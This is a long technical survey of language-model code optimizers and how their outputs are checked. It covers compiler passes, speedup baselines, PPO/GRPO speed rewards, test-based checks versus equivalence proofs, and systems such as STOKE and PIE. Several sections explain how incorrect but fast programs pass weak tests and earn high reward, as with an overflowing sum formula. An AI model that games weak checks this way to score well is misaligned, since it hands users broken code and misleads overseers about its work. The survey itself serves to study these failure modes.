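# Language-model code optimizers trained with speedup rewards and equivalence checks

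## What a code optimizer does and how its output is checked

A code optimizer turns a program into one that does the same job with fewer resources. The goal is usually a shorter running time and sometimes a smaller program. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run, have for decades included optimizers that follow hand-written rules. Since 2023, researchers have also trained large language models to optimize code. Some of these models rewrite the program themselves, while others choose which of a compiler's existing transformations to apply.

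Each project had to choose how to check that the new program still behaves like the old one. This choice matters most when training rewards speed directly, because any faster program that passes the check is treated as equivalent and earns reward. This includes shortcuts, which are changes that raise the measured speed and pass the check without being the improvement the researchers wanted.

### From source code to machine code

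Programmers write source code in a language such as C++, and processors execute machine code. Assembly is the readable form of machine code, with roughly one instruction per line. Most compilers first translate source code into an intermediate representation (IR), which is simpler than source code and less tied to one processor than assembly. LLVM, the open-source compiler framework that the C and C++ compiler Clang is built on, uses an IR called LLVM IR through every phase of compilation.

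Much of the optimizing happens on the IR, in steps that compiler engineers call passes. LLVM divides them mainly into analysis passes, which collect facts about the program, and transform passes, which change it. A transform can be tiny: the pass `instcombine` turns "add 1, then add 1 again" into "add 2". The order of the passes (the pass sequence) matters too, as this loop shows:

```c
int s = 0;
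for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    s += i;
```

The pass `indvars` can replace the loop's final value of `s` with a direct calculation placed after the loop. Nothing then depends on the loop, so a later pass, `loop-deletion`, can remove it. If `loop-deletion` runs first, it cannot remove the loop because the program still uses the loop's result.

Compilers differ on whether to replace a loop with a formula. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) compiled a nearly identical loop with GCC and Clang. Clang replaced it with a formula, while GCC, even at its `-O3` setting, kept a loop that adds several numbers at a time. According to *How LLVM optimizes power sums* (2019), GCC's developers hold back deliberately, because a formula can be slower than a short loop and the programmer may know that the loop is short. In the post's benchmark for a sum of sixth powers, the formula was faster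 only when the loop count exceeded 5.

Most people pick an optimization level instead of individual passes. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* lists what each level turns on. At `-O0`, the default, the compiler skips most optimization so that compiling is quick and debugging is predictable. `-O3` favors speed and adds further loop transformations to everything in `-O2`. `-Oz` strongly favors small code, even if the program may execute more instructions because they take fewer bytes to encode. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) trained the models in *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* to choose LLVM passes that make programs smaller, so they compared their results with `-Oz`. Their figures are percentages of bytes saved and don't translate into running time.

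### Speedup and what it is measured against

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so 2× means half the time. The old program is the baseline, and a speedup is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers compiled it. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that `gcc -O3` alone made a set of test programs run 2.65× faster than `gcc -O0` did. They had picked programs on which the compiler helps a lot, so the typical gap is probably smaller. A model that only matched `-O3` on those programs would score 1× against an `-O3` baseline and 2.65× against an `-O0` baseline. Wei and colleagues used `-O3`, the harder baseline. Their task is superoptimization, the search for a faster program with the same behavior, starting from code that a compiler has already optimized.

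The speedup also depends on the compiler. Replacing the summing loop with a formula is an algorithmic gain, because the loop's running time grows with n and the formula's does not. With GCC, the speedup is therefore limited only by the largest n in the tests. Clang makes the replacement itself, so the same edit would probably give almost no speedup. GCC's trick of adding two numbers per step is a constant-factor gain, since the loop still takes twice as long when n doubles.

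One convention that affects almost every average in this field is to count a wrong or slower output as a speedup of exactly 1, because a user can always keep the original code. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a dataset of speed improvements from programming contests, uses this rule, as do Wei and colleagues. The average therefore cannot fall below 1×, and a model that fails often but occasionally produces a large speedup can still look good, so the share of correct outputs should be reported alongside the average.

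The second is best-of-k, which samples k candidate programs for each problem and keeps the fastest that passes the check. This helps a great deal because models' outputs vary, but it also makes selecting a wrong program that passes the check more likely. If one sample in twenty is wrong, very fast, and passes anyway, a single sample has a 5% chance of being such a program. Among eight samples, the chance of at least one is about 34%, and picking the fastest will tend to select it.

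### Two ways to train the model

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers further train a model that already writes code on examples that pair an input with a desired output. The training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the desired output more probable. Shypula and colleagues used pairs of slower and faster programs, and Cummins and colleagues used pass sequences that a long search had found to produce small code. Speed or size affects the training only through the choice of examples. Researchers don't run the model's own programs during this training, so the model isn't rewarded for beating its examples or penalized for broken code that plausibly resembles them.

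Reinforcement learning drops the desired output and scores what the model itself writes. The model samples a program, a test harness compiles and runs it, and the result becomes a number, the reward. Training then makes high-reward outputs more likely. A speed reward is one that grows with measured speed. Wei and colleagues use about the simplest version possible:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the program fails to compile or fails any test} \\ t_{\text{old}}/t_{\text{new}} & \text{if it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

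There is no partial credit, and no term for anything the tests leave out.

The two usual algorithms for turning such rewards into updates are PPO and GRPO. Both work from an advantage, a measure of how much better a sample did than expected. PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, limits how far one round of updates can move the model. Let ρ be the new probability of a sampled output divided by its old probability, and Â its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

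$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

If ε is 0.2, for example, the objective stops rising once a good output has become 20% more likely, so training doesn't keep pushing the model toward a single sample that happened to score well. In language-model training, PPO normally estimates the expected reward with a second network, called a value function.

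GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), saves memory by doing without that network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes each output's advantage from the group's rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the calculation subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the standard implementation also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model.

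With a speed reward, a gap in the tests can make training discourage good programs as well as reward bad ones. Suppose the model writes four programs for one prompt. Two fail a test and score 0, one matches the baseline's speed and scores 1, and one is a correct improvement that scores 1.4. The mean is 0.6, so the update favors the last two, especially the faster one. Now replace one of the failures with an incorrect program that passes the tests and runs ten times as fast as the baseline. It scores 10, which raises the mean to 3.1. The correct 1.4× program is now below average, so the update makes it less likely.

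### Tests and proofs

Ideally, the check would establish that two programs agree on every possible input, but this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for all pairs of programs. For any program M, we can write a program A that prints 0 and a program B that runs M, discards its output, and then prints 0. A and B behave identically exactly when M eventually finishes. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could therefore always decide whether a program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

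The result concerns all programs at once, and many individual pairs are easy to check. But a training run needs a verdict on every program the model writes, so researchers use weaker checks. Most use a test-based check, which runs both programs on a finite set of inputs and compares the outputs. It takes little compute, works on any program that runs, and rarely rejects a correct one. However, it accepts any program that is right on the tested inputs, even if it is wrong on others. Some projects split their tests into visible ones, whose results the optimizer can use while it works, and hidden ones for the final score. This guards against programs fitted to particular test cases, but not against errors on kinds of input that both sets lack.

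The alternative is an equivalence proof, a computer-checked argument that two programs agree on every input within stated bounds. Typically, a tool translates both programs into logic, and a solver then searches for an input on which the new program doesn't match the original. Such an input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the programs are proven equivalent within those bounds.

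A valid optimization can change a C program's result if the program performs an operation that C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or overflowing a signed integer. Compilers use this freedom when they optimize. GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* gives the example of a compiler simplifying `(i*2000)/1000` to `i*2`. With 32-bit integers and i = 1,073,742, the first expression typically evaluates to −2,147,483 and the second to 2,147,484. The simplification is still valid because the original multiplication overflows, and C doesn't define the result of that overflow.

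Tools such as Alive2, a checker for LLVM IR, test for refinement, because requiring identical outputs would reject many legitimate optimizations. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines refinement to mean that, on every possible input, the new function shows only behaviors that the old one could have shown. An optimizer may therefore replace undefined behavior with defined behavior, but not the reverse.

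Tools that prove equivalence commonly follow loops for only a limited number of iterations to keep the problem manageable, and even then the solver may run out of time. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, lists floating-point arithmetic, wide integer division and complex memory operations as common causes of timeouts. Anyone who uses a prover in training has to decide how to score a timeout. Scoring it as a failure steers the model away from some correct programs, but scoring it as a pass can reward the incorrect programs that the proof was meant to catch.

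### The sum from 1 to n

Shypula and colleagues open their paper with two programs. The slower one adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the faster one prints `n*(n+1)/2`. The two are mathematically equivalent. But suppose both programs store all their numbers as 32-bit signed integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. The arithmetic from here on is not from the paper.

The formula multiplies before it halves, so its intermediate value is about twice the answer. At n = 46,340 the product is 2,147,441,940, which just fits. At n = 46,341 it is 2,147,534,622, which does not. The loop never holds anything larger than the answer itself, and so it stays correct up to n = 65,535. On an ordinary processor, where an overflowing product wraps around to a negative number, the results are these:

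| n | Loop | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 46,340 | 1,073,720,970 | 1,073,720,970 |
| 46,341 | 1,073,767,311 | −1,073,716,337 |
| 65,535 | 2,147,450,880 | −32,768 |

The formula is wrong for all 19,195 values of n from 46,341 to 65,535. It still passes a test suite that stops at n = 10,000, and then receives a high speed reward. Measuring code coverage would not help, because a single test with n = 10 executes every line of both programs.

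Adding more tests helps only if some of them use inputs that trigger the error. Nine values drawn uniformly at random from 1 to 65,535 would expose it about 96% of the time, whereas a thousand values below 46,341 never would. Testing all 65,535 inputs is feasible here, since it takes about two billion additions, or a few seconds. But a program that reads just two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, which is too many to test.

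A correct version is almost as fast. In Godbolt's listing, Clang checks that the input is positive and then does the multiplication in 64-bit registers. On a test suite with small n, the correct and incorrect formulas earn practically the same reward, so training does not favor the correct one.

The check for a positive input also matters. For n = −2, the loop never runs and the program returns 0, while the formula alone gives 1. This difference is an error only if the program is supposed to handle such inputs, and a contest problem would normally state that n is at least 1.

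Above 65,535 the loop itself overflows, so its behavior is undefined and refinement allows the replacement to do anything. Between 46,341 and 65,535 the loop returns a definite answer but the formula's behavior is undefined, which is one of the refinement failures that Lopes and Regehr list.

A prover that limits how many loop iterations it checks could still miss the overflow. The version of Alive2 that they describe follows each loop for a single iteration. It should reject the bare formula, but only because the programs differ at n = −2, where the loop does not run. If n is restricted to values of at least 1, the only case within its bound is n = 1, where both programs return 1. To reach the overflow by unrolling, it would have to follow the loop through 46,341 iterations.

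## Learned program optimizers before 2023

Loops were a problem for superoptimizers long before anyone used language models. The first superoptimizers listed every possible program in order of length and stopped at the first that matched the original. Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer reached programs of 12 instructions, and only when limited to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. The 64-bit x86 instruction set, which most desktop and server processors use, has nearly 400. With 400 kinds, there are about 4×10²⁸ ordered sequences of 11 instructions, not counting the choice of registers.

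*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) searched for faster programs at random instead of enumerating every candidate. Much of the later work on learned optimizers either builds on its system, STOKE, or is presented as an alternative to it.

### Random search with a proof at the end

STOKE makes one small random change at a time to a program. It might replace an instruction's operation or one of its inputs, exchange two instructions, or delete one. It then gives the changed program R a cost, where lower is better:

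$$c(R) = \mathrm{eq}(R) + \mathrm{perf}(R)$$

To compute the first term, STOKE runs the candidate R and the original on a set of test inputs (32 by default), counts the output bits that differ, and adds penalties for crashes. The second term estimates running time by adding up the typical delay of each instruction in R. Timing every candidate would take far too long, so STOKE times only the best few at the end.

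A change from R to R* that lowers the cost always goes through. One that raises it goes through with probability

$$\exp\big(-\beta\,[c(R^*) - c(R)]\big).$$

Schkufza and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the search still has a 37% chance of accepting a change that makes ten more output bits wrong at the same estimated speed. This lets it pass through incorrect programs on the way to better ones.

STOKE's best-known result is a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library. Starting from 116 lines of unoptimized compiler output, STOKE found an 11-instruction version that ran 1.6× faster than the `gcc -O3` code and slightly faster than OpenSSL's handwritten assembly. STOKE's version computes a 128-bit product with a single instruction, where GCC's uses four multiplications.

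When a candidate passed every test, STOKE sent it to a prover, which limited STOKE to short programs. The prover translated the original program and the candidate into logic one instruction at a time. This required a fixed list of instructions, but a loop can run any number of times, so STOKE handled only loop-free code, with at most 50 instructions in each rewrite. Longer code was also harder to verify because every pair of memory accesses added a constraint. The solver got stuck on two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions unless STOKE left their arithmetic out of the logic. Even on these short programs, the prover completed well under 100 checks per second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs. That was too slow to check every candidate in a random search, so Schkufza and colleagues used the tests to filter candidates first.

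Because STOKE was restricted to loop-free code, it could improve only the body of a loop that doubles every number in a linked list. It kept an instruction that reloads a pointer from memory on every iteration, whereas GCC moves that work out of the loop. STOKE's version was slower than the `gcc -O3` code.

### Where the tests misled the search

Counting wrong bits gives partial credit, which can lead a search toward the wrong program. One of STOKE's benchmarks rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has exactly one bit set, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. It scores almost perfectly but contains nothing useful for building the right program. When STOKE started from random instructions, it failed on this benchmark and on two others with similar near misses. It found good versions of all three when it started from the compiler's code.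 The prover would have rejected the zero program, so here the misleading score wasted search time but didn't produce a false result.

Without the prover, STOKE can return an incorrect program if its tests are weak. The tutorial in STOKE's README uses the example of a function that counts the bits set in a 64-bit integer. The original loops over the bits, and the ideal replacement is a single instruction, `popcntq`, which cut the demonstration program's running time from 1.05 to 0.13 seconds. But x86 also has `popcntl`, which counts only the lower 32 bits. If no test input has a bit set in the upper half, STOKE sometimes returns `popcntl` instead.

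Holding back tests doesn't necessarily fix this. The tutorial uses 8 tests during the search and another 1,016 to check the result, but if all of them come from a run that never passes a large number to the function, the wrong instruction passes all 1,024. STOKE's bounded prover can catch the error if it follows the loop for more than 32 iterations, but by default it follows only 2.

*Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client* (Churchill, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to loops. It used a bounded proof to guide the search and a full proof, covering every number of iterations, to verify the result. On 13 string functions from the C standard library, the average speedup was 25% over the versions Google shipped with Native Client, a Chrome system that confined compiled code for safety. Native Client's special requirements for compiled code may have left more room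 for improvement than usual. The *STOKE* README still warns users not to expect the tool to improve a generic loop beyond what GCC or LLVM produces at `-O3`.

### Learning which rewrites to try

STOKE did not learn from one program to the next, so it was as likely to propose a floating-point instruction for a program that shuffles bits as for one that does physics. In *Learning to superoptimize programs*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) kept STOKE's search but trained its probabilities of proposing each kind of change and each instruction. They used REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which also include PPO and GRPO. The reward was the reduction in cost that a choice led to later in the search.

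Their first benchmark was a set of 25 short bit-manipulation programs, which they expanded by generating alternative starting points for each. They measured the lowest cost the search reached as a percentage of the starting cost:

| How STOKE chose its proposals | Final cost on test programs |
|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 53.7% |
| Learned probabilities, the same for every program | 31.8% |
| Learned probabilities that depend on the program | 31.5% |

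Nearly all of the gain came from the 2,912 numbers in the middle row, which did not depend on the program being optimized. A network with 1.4 million parameters that took the program's instructions as input did only slightly better. All 25 programs do similar things, so success on this benchmark depends mostly on knowing which instructions are useful for bit manipulation. Bunel and colleagues also trained on a more varied set of programs, which they generated automatically because they had no large collection of real ones. On that set, the network that took the program as input clearly beat plain STOKE.

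In 2021, Shypula, who later led the work on performance-improving edits, and several coauthors gathered more than 25,000 x86-64 functions from open-source projects for *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*. They used the functions to train a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that reads one sequence of tokens and writes another. The model could write a complete replacement for a function, whereas STOKE had to reach one by making random changes one at a time.

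SILO (Self Imitation Learning for Optimization) uses self-imitation learning, in which a model samples outputs, keeps those that score well, and trains on them as if someone had supplied them. This falls between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because the model learns from fixed examples that it found itself.

SILO addresses a shortage of training examples that beat the compiler. Running a compiler with and without optimization can produce millions of pairs of assembly programs, but the optimized version is never better than what the compiler can produce, and a model trained on such pairs rarely beat `gcc -O3`. SILO improved on `gcc -O3` for 5.9% of the test functions, more than five times the rate of that model or of a standard policy-gradient learner.

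The policy-gradient learner probably did badly because sampled functions are so rarely both correct and faster. The learner typically uses each such function for one update and then discards it, whereas self-imitation keeps it as a training example.

The 5.9% is the share of functions that became faster. It doesn't measure how much faster they became, so it isn't comparable with an average speedup such as the 1.46× over `gcc -O3` that Wei and colleagues reached in 2025. The compiler's code may already be the best available for some short functions, so the other 94.1% are not necessarily all failures.

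A success rate this low also makes the correctness check more important. If the check accepted a wrong but faster rewrite for 1% of the functions, those errors would make up about a sixth of a reported 5.9% success rate. Self-imitation can make the problem worse, because the model learns to copy the wrong rewrites that the check accepts.

Functions from ordinary projects are harder to test than bit-manipulation puzzles. According to the *STOKE* README, randomly generated inputs often work poorly on code that both branches and reads memory through pointers. A random number in a register is rarely the address of meaningful data. The README's alternative is to derive inputs by following the paths through the code, but this works poorly when there are many paths or memory accesses.

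### Learning edits from contest solutions

All of this work was on assembly, where most of the available gains are constant-factor. Compilers had trouble finding better algorithms, which until then only people had found. In *Learning to Improve Code Efficiency*, Chen, Tarlow and colleagues (2022) tried to learn algorithmic improvements from Google Code Jam, a programming competition in which tens of thousands of people had solved the same 180 or so problems. The median solution took more than twice as long as one at the 90th percentile for speed.

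The archive contained solutions but no edits, so Chen and colleagues made their own pairs. They matched correct Python solutions to the same problem that had similar text, and kept a pair if one solution ran at least 1.2× faster than the other. This gave them 806,041 training pairs, about 4,500 per problem, so the data is less varied than its size suggests. Many of the "edits" are differences between two people's programs rather than changes anyone made.

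The running times were another weakness. Shypula and colleagues later found that the recorded times in CodeNet, a different archive of contest solutions, were inconsistent. They note that server load and the operating system can change a program's time between runs. If Code Jam's times had similar noise, some pairs with a 1.2× difference would contain no real improvement. Choosing programs with similar text probably makes this worse, because near-identical programs tend to run at nearly the same speed, so noise accounts for more of the measured difference.

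A slow program can have many faster versions, so Chen and colleagues built a model that suggests several. During training, the model encodes a slow program and a faster version of it as vectors, subtracts one from the other, and replaces the difference with the nearest of 64 learned vectors. Each learned vector comes to represent a type of edit. After training, a user can run the model on a slow program with each vector in turn to get 64 suggestions. One suggestion introduced a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest item, and another ended a loop early.

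The model's suggestions could not be run, because Chen and colleagues had replaced all variable names, function names and strings with generic tokens to focus the model on structure. They therefore scored correctness and efficiency by text similarity. For correctness they used BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts overlapping sequences of words, here between the model's output and known faster solutions to the same problem. The model averaged 0.760 out of 1, against 0.572 for an ordinary Transformer trained on the same pairs.

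Text similarity is a very weak correctness check. If the right answer is `n*(n+1)//2`, then `n*(n-1)//2` differs by one character but is wrong for every positive n. A correct solution that no contestant had thought of could also score badly. Chen and colleagues intended the output as hints for a programmer to check, and a hint can be useful without being correct. But the similarity score doesn't measure whether the model speeds up any program.

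A stricter measure gave credit only for exactly reproducing a known faster solution, with more credit for the fastest ones. The model averaged 0.359 on 100 test programs when only the best of its 64 suggestions for each was counted, so it must have reproduced a known solution for at least 36 of them. This is less impressive than it sounds because Chen and colleagues split their data by program rather than by problem. The model had therefore probably trained on other solutions to the same problems, and it may have memorized some of the exact matches. Picking the best suggestion also required the list of known answers, which someone optimizing a new program wouldn't have.

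### Performance fixes in real C# projects

DeepPERF, also from 2022, is the closest of these systems to everyday software development. Its developers trained a model on English text and source code, then fine-tuned it to write patches that make C# applications faster. They tested it on real performance fixes that experts had checked. In about 53% of cases, the model could produce the same improvement as the human developer, and in about 34% it matched the developer's text exactly. Like Chen and colleagues' exact-match score, these figures measure agreement with a known answer, so a different fix that works equally well doesn't count.

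The developers also tested the model's patches on 50 open-source C# projects, using unit tests to check behavior and benchmarks to measure processor time and memory allocation. They then submitted 28 optimizations to project owners in 19 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The owners had approved 11 of the requests when the developers reported their results.

Projects often have unit tests but no performance benchmarks. *PerfBench* (Garg, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sundaresan, 2025), a later benchmark from members of the same group, defines a performance bug as one that wastes resources without making the program behave incorrectly. An ordinary test suite can therefore pass both before and after the fix, so a pass doesn't show whether a patch improved performance or did nothing. Someone has to write a separate benchmark that exercises the slow code for each bug, and PerfBench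 contains 81 bugs.

DeepPERF's strongest check was approval by a project's owner, which neither STOKE nor the Code Jam model had. An owner may know which inputs the program has to handle and can reject a change that passes every test but makes the code harder to maintain. But a person can't review every program a model writes during training, so this check was available only after training.

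## 2023: Training on programmers' own speed improvements

Chen and colleagues could not run the programs their Code Jam model wrote, and the running times they trained it on may have been noisy. In 2023, Shypula and colleagues avoided both problems with PIE (Performance-Improving Edits), a dataset of C++ programs that compile and run, with tests for each programming problem and running times all measured on the same simulated processor. They used it to prompt and fine-tune existing language models.

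### Building the pairs

The programs come from CodeNet, IBM's archive of contest solutions. Contestants often submit a working solution and then improve it. Shypula and colleagues put each person's submissions to a problem in order of date and dropped those that the contest's judging system had rejected as wrong or too slow. They then paired each remaining program with every later one, so four accepted submissions give up to six pairs. They kept a pair only if

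$$\frac{t_{\text{earlier}} - t_{\text{later}}}{t_{\text{earlier}}} > 0.10,$$

which is a speedup of just over 1.11×.

This left 77,967 training pairs from 1,474 problems, 2,544 validation pairs from 77 problems and 978 test pairs from 41 problems. The training set has about a tenth as many pairs as Chen and colleagues had, but covers roughly eight times as many problems. No problem appears in more than one set, so the training pairs can't include other solutions to a test problem, which was possible with the Code Jam data. The models may still have seen some of those solutions earlier, since they had already trained on large amounts of public code and CodeNet was public by 2021.

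Shypula and colleagues deliberately paired programs by the same person. In an early version of the paper, they reasoned that two such programs share naming and layout and are mostly identical apart from a few targeted changes. A model then has less to learn than it would from programs by two different people, where the improvement is mixed up with differences in style.

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization* that pairs of programs by the same programmer confine a model to one person's way of thinking, which mostly produces local changes. They pooled everyone's solutions to each PIE training problem, sorted them by running time and paired slower programs with faster ones regardless of who wrote them, keeping the number of pairs per problem the same. With one sample, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B averaged a 2.95×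 speedup after training on the original pairs and 5.22× after training on the new ones. Its share of correct programs also rose from 46.52% to 61.55%.

However, Ye and colleagues filled their dataset with the pairs with the largest speedups, whereas PIE's full training set includes any pair above the 10% threshold. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating bigger improvements rather than from mixing programmers. Separating these effects would require comparing both kinds of pair at similar speedups.

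### Timing the same program twice

The inconsistencies in CodeNet's recorded times can be large. Shypula and colleagues found two submissions of the same template code to one problem, with one recorded as 2.44× faster than the other. The sample entry in their first code repository is a Python edit that replaces a loop with a formula. CodeNet's times show a 39% reduction in running time, but when the researchers timed both versions themselves, the new one was about 1% slower. The inputs were probably so small that starting Python took longer than either calculation.

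Timing the programs again on an ordinary computer is also unreliable. Shypula and colleagues used Hyperfine, a benchmarking tool, on 500 pairs in which the "slow" and "fast" programs were identical. The speedup should have been 1× every time, but it averaged 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×.

Random timing errors raise the average of speedup ratios. If one of two identical programs happens to take twice as long as the other, the measured speedup is 2× or 0.5×, depending on which one was slow, and those two results average 1.25×. The usual scoring rules raise the average further. Counting every slowdown as 1× brings it to 1.5×, and keeping the fastest of eight samples favors the luckiest measurement. If the errors were independent, a model that returned its input unchanged eight times would have about a one-in-three chance of getting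 at least one result from the top 5%.

The early version of the paper dealt with noise by running each program 25 times and applying a significance test. Repetition averages out errors that vary from run to run, but it doesn't help if the machine is busy throughout one program's 25 runs and idle during the other's.

Shypula and colleagues therefore switched to gem5, which simulates a processor in software and calculates how long a program would take to run on it. They configured it to simulate an Intel Skylake processor and ran 42.8 million simulations to label the dataset. They compiled the programs with `gcc -O3`, so the speedups are in addition to those from the compiler's own optimizations.

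The gem5 simulator always reports the same time for a deterministic program on the same input. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the results, and random timing variation no longer affects which of eight samples is measured as fastest. Timeouts are an exception, as Shypula and colleagues warn in their code repository. A slower host computer takes longer to run the simulation, so it may cut off a program that a faster one would finish.

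Simulated times from gem5 are repeatable but can be inaccurate. *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis* (2024) compared gem5 with a real Skylake-family processor on 228 numerical benchmarks. gem5's cycle counts were off by 87% on average, though it ranked the programs fairly well (0.84 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect). The paper used this comparison to support a competing simulator, and its benchmarks were tight numerical loops, unlike most contest programs. But *Portable Targeted Sampling Framework Using LLVM* (2025) also reports errors above 600% for gem5 models on real applications, despite errors below 5% on many small benchmarks.

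Since speedup is a ratio, an error that affects both programs equally cancels out. Errors can distort the speedup when the faster program uses the processor differently from the slower one. For example, gem5 doesn't model the cache that lets a real Skylake reuse instructions it has already decoded, so it underestimates performance at that stage of execution. It also doesn't support vector instructions (which process several numbers at once) newer than the SSE family. A program that used newer ones would presumably fail in gem5, however fast it was on a real processor.

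Simulation is also slow. In the 2024 comparison, gem5 simulated about 110,000 instructions per second, so two minutes of simulation would cover about 13 million instructions, which a real processor executes in a few milliseconds. Shypula and colleagues removed tests that ran for more than two minutes in gem5. If their setup ran at a similar rate, the remaining tests involve little computation, and the measured speedups would understate the benefit of algorithms that are faster only on large inputs.

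### The tests

An optimized program counts as correct only if it passes every test. CodeNet has about four tests per problem, so Shypula and colleagues added tests that AlphaCode, a DeepMind project on contest programming, had generated with a language model. After they removed the slow tests, the median number of tests per problem was 82.5 in the training set and 104 in the test set.

*ECO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the tests are exact or near duplicates, so they cover less than the figure of 104 suggests. It also reports that more than 600 of the 978 test pairs come from three problems. An average over PIE's test set therefore mostly measures performance on those three problems, and a gap in the tests for one of them could affect hundreds of results.

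For their own experiments, Kim and colleagues cut the test set to 255 programs, with at most ten per problem. They also kept at most ten tests for each, partly because a full evaluation in gem5 can take days. Limiting the programs per problem fixes the balance, but using fewer tests makes the check weaker. A program that fails exactly one of 104 tests would pass a random ten of them about 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues chose their tests to avoid duplicates, which should work better than a random choice, but ten tests still leave a lot unchecked.

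PIE has no hidden tests. Best-of-eight uses the same tests to reject wrong programs, time the rest, and select and score the fastest, so no later step catches a wrong program that passes. Anyone who wants the best-of-eight speedups on their own code needs a good set of tests. Without one, the single-sample results are a better guide to the speedup to expect.

More tests would have been fairly easy to make, because running the original program on any valid input gives the expected output. Ye and colleagues later did this with inputs written by a language model, which then revised its optimized code using the test results. This raised the share of correct programs from 61.55% to 74.54%. The extra tests could still miss errors that the model's inputs didn't trigger.

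### Showing the model similar edits

Shypula and colleagues first tried prompting models without training them. When they asked GPT-4 to think about how to optimize a program before rewriting it, the average speedup was 1.32× with one sample and 1.58× with the best of eight. When they instead added two random pairs from the training set to a plain request, the averages were 1.25× and 1.44×.

Choosing relevant pairs worked much better. In retrieval prompting, a separate model converts every program into a vector, and a search finds the training pairs whose vectors are closest to the new program's. The prompt shows each slow program followed by its faster version, and ends with the program to optimize. With four retrieved pairs, GPT-4 achieved an average speedup of 2.53× with one sample and 3.93× with the best of eight. With one sample, 79.35% of its programs were correct, compared with 63.09%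 when it reasoned without examples.

An example can solve a different problem from the program being optimized. For a program that shortens a string and adds three dots, the nearest training example was one that counts runs of identical letters. The faster version of that example replaces a stack with a simple counter and reads characters with quicker functions. Only the second change is useful for the string program.

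Kim and colleagues argue that searching for similar code often finds programs with similar variable names or arithmetic rather than programs that are slow for the same reason. They had a model describe why each training program was slow, then searched those descriptions instead of the code. They also wrote rules that detect common problems, such as recursion that recomputes the same values. On their rebalanced test set, OpenAI's o4-mini, without fine-tuning on PIE, averaged a 1.99× speedup with plain instructions and 7.81× with this guidance, keeping the best of five samples in both cases. Fine-tuning the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on PIE pairs gave 3.73×. PIE therefore remained useful as a source of examples for models that researchers could not fine-tune. *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (2025) repeats the retrieval after each rewrite.

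### Fine-tuning, speed tags and synthetic programs

Most of the highest scores in the PIE paper came from fine-tuning. Shypula and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service and CodeLlama, Meta's open code model, on their own hardware. They trained some models on all the pairs and others on a selection of 4,085 pairs with the highest speedups, with at most four per problem. They trained GPT-3.5 only on the selection because of the cost.

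| Model and method | Speedup, one sample | Correct, one sample | Speedup, best of 8 | Correct, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning prompt | 1.32× | 63.09% | 1.58× | 84.87% |
| GPT-4, four retrieved pairs | 2.53× | 79.35% | 3.93× | 95.71% |
| CodeLlama 13B, four retrieved pairs | 1.29× | 26.99% | 2.04× | 62.58% |
| CodeLlama 13B, tuned on all pairs | 1.52× | 55.42% | 2.71× | 75.46% |
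| CodeLlama 13B, tuned on selected pairs | 1.43× | 70.55% | 3.43× | 85.07% |
| CodeLlama 13B, tuned on all pairs with speed tags | 2.95× | 38.55% | 5.65× | 70.96% |
| GPT-3.5, tuned on selected pairs | 2.70× | 59.10% | 6.74× | 95.40% |
| GPT-3.5, tuned on selected and synthetic pairs | 3.02× | 61.55% | 6.86× | 95.09% |

Training CodeLlama 13B on the selected pairs, about 5% of the data, gave a higher best-of-eight speedup than training on the full set, and the model wrote correct programs more often. Its single-sample speedup was slightly lower.

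Training with LoRA, which needs fewer resources because it adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, produced little speedup. CodeLlama 13B reached only 1.17× when the best of eight generated programs was counted, even though 91% of its best-of-eight results were correct. A model can easily be correct by changing very little, so a high correctness score alone isn't much of an achievement in this task.

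The full training set mixes small improvements with large ones, and ordinary fine-tuning does not favor the large ones. Shypula and colleagues therefore ranked the optimized solutions to each problem by speed, labelled the top 10% "10/10", the next 10% "9/10", and so on, and put the label in the training prompt. When using the trained model, they always asked for 10/10. This method uses speed in training, but it is still supervised fine-tuning without a speed reward, so the model gets no feedback when an ambitious rewrite breaks the program.

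With one sample, tags raised CodeLlama 13B's average speedup from 1.52× to 2.95× but reduced its correctness from 55.42% to 38.55%. In rounded numbers, out of 100 programs the untagged model made 13 at least 10% faster, left 43 correct but without such a gain, and broke 45. The tagged model made 32 faster, left 7 without such a gain, and broke 61. Most programs therefore gained nothing from the tagged model, and since failures count as 1×, the 32 successes must have averaged about 7× to produce a mean of 2.95×.

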